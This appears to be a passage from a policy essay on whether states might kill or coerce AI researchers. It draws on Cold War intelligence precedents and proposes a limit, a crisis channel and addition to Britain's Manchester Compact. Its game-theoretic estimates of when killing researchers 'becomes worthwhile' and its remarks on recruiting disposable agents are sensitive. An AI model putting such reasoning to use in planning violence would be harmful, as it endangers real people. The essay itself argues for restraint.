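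A state could also find someone who already hates AI companies and give them money or encouragement. The FBI said the Palantir case was consistent with the Russian services' increasing use of criminals and other "disposable agents". Such a recruit might not know who was paying. The KGB had to cultivate Wadi Haddad for years, but a modern service can approach a stranger by text message and never meet them.

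Mistaken blame is the opposite danger. In December 2025, a gunman killed Nuno Loureiro, who led fusion research at MIT, and believers in the "missing scientists" theory added him to their list. In April 2026, the FBI announced that the killer had acted alone, probably out of disappointment with his own life and career. Four months would be a long time for two governments to wait for such a finding if a leading AI researcher had been shot and politicians were already naming a culprit.

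With a gain of 2, the chance of attribution can fall far before killing becomes worthwhile, so this confusion does little harm as long as individual researchers are easy to replace. It matters much more if a victim's death might delay the rival by a month or two.

### Former intelligence officers at the labs

The leading AI companies have begun to hire people who know how foreign intelligence services work. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Constantin (2026) cites a Financial Times report for this in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, sits on the company's board. David Cohen, twice a deputy director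 of the CIA, is on Anthropic's national security advisory council.

These appointments are mainly a response to spying. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns that competitors and people working for foreign states could pressure its employees. Such pressure is closer to the methods the KGB used on potential recruits than to assassination. The MAIM ladder also includes the extortion of insiders, as a form of sabotage, so the first AI employees harmed by a foreign state may be threatened rather than killed.

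A veteran of the CIA or FBI may know whom to call in Washington when something looks like a foreign operation, and may be better than most at telling a real operation from the work of a crank. But the more former intelligence officers a company employs, the easier it is for Beijing to describe it as part of American intelligence. A researcher there who has never worked for any government might then look less like a civilian to a service choosing its targets. Chinese companies with ties to the army have the same problem with how Americans see them.

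### What a workable limit would need

Cold War veterans never agreed on whether their rule covered defectors, relatives or only serving officers. Governments would have to settle this at the start for any limit on AI. A list of names would be the worst way to do it, since every hostile service could use it to find targets. Covering only the employees of certain companies would leave out university researchers, and covering only "important" researchers would lead the two sides to argue over each victim. It would be simpler to forbid killing, injuring or kidnapping anyone who works on AI, or their relatives, in peacetime. That would protect the technicians at a data center and a professor at a military university such as Feng's. In wartime the law already permits attacks on soldiers who do research, and two governments are unlikely to give that up for AI alone.

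Researchers who have changed countries may need protection most. The KGB mainly killed people whom Moscow regarded as traitors, and Beijing might see a Chinese engineer who moved to an American lab similarly. A limit that let each state treat its own citizens as it liked would not protect these researchers, just as the Cold War restraint did not protect defectors.

The two governments would also have to decide whether an arrest could break the limit. Arresting a visitor who has stolen secrets is ordinary police work, but a government can invent a charge when it wants a hostage. Moscow treated the FBI's arrest of Vladimir Galkin as a breach of an unwritten rule, although Washington had never publicly accepted such a rule. Each government might only need to promise to explain any arrest quickly through a private channel and to give the other's diplomats prompt access to the prisoner.

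Such a channel would be most useful in the first days after a death. Colby's officers met the KGB in Vienna to ask whether it had been involved in Welch's murder, and an AI researcher's murder would raise the same question. If the attacker was a lone citizen with a grudge, the victim's government could say so privately before rumours spread. If the evidence pointed abroad, the accused government could hand over what it knew, and the victim's government would know if it refused. The channel would probably be safest between intelligence services, which are used to talking to enemies, with someone responsible for passing on companies' complaints. It would have to exist before the first murder, because neither side would want to look weak by proposing it afterwards.

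Each side should also know roughly what would follow a breach. The endless mutual killing in the model deters strongly, but it would be a terrible policy, especially if the first accusation is wrong. Britain's expulsion of Soviet officials after Oleg Lyalin's defection badly damaged the KGB without physically harming anyone. A similar response to the murder of a researcher might combine expulsions with sanctions and a public account of the evidence. If the attacker lost 10 in the next period and nothing after that, the loss would count as 9 today. Deterring a killing worth 2 would then require a chance of attribution above about 22 percent, instead of 6 percent. The milder response therefore depends more on identifying the killer, but a government can lift sanctions if it has blamed the wrong country.

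A promise that bound only a state's own officers would be nearly useless. In Operation Vint, the KGB meant to use Haddad's men so that nobody would suspect Moscow. Each government would have to answer for attacks by anyone it paid, armed or directed, whether or not it had chosen the victim. Deciding what to do about allies would be harder. Washington could avoid killing anyone itself but give a partner the address of a researcher it wanted dead, and the victim's country would hardly care which of them had carried out the killing. A serious limit would also forbid giving that kind of help, although outsiders could seldom prove it had happened.

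### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for an international agreement on AI to be known as the Manchester Compact. Britain will pursue it when it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The announcement from the Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), describes four guardrails:

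- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

All four concern what AI might do and how its developers behave, and none deals with violence against researchers or attacks on AI projects. The murder of an engineer is neither an AI incident nor a failure of oversight. Existing treaty law doesn't cover such a murder either, since the 1973 convention on attacks against diplomats protects officials and not the employees of a private company. Mazarr's proposal that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI progress comes closer, because murdering the people responsible for that progress would presumably break the promise.

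The compact is at an early stage, and Britain's AI Security Institute has not yet published the standards that governments are to discuss. A sentence about the safety of researchers would be easy to add, and governments would give up little by accepting it. The United States, China and Russia belong to the G20, but it does not include Israel, which has openly killed a rival's scientists, or Iran, which has threatened American technology companies.
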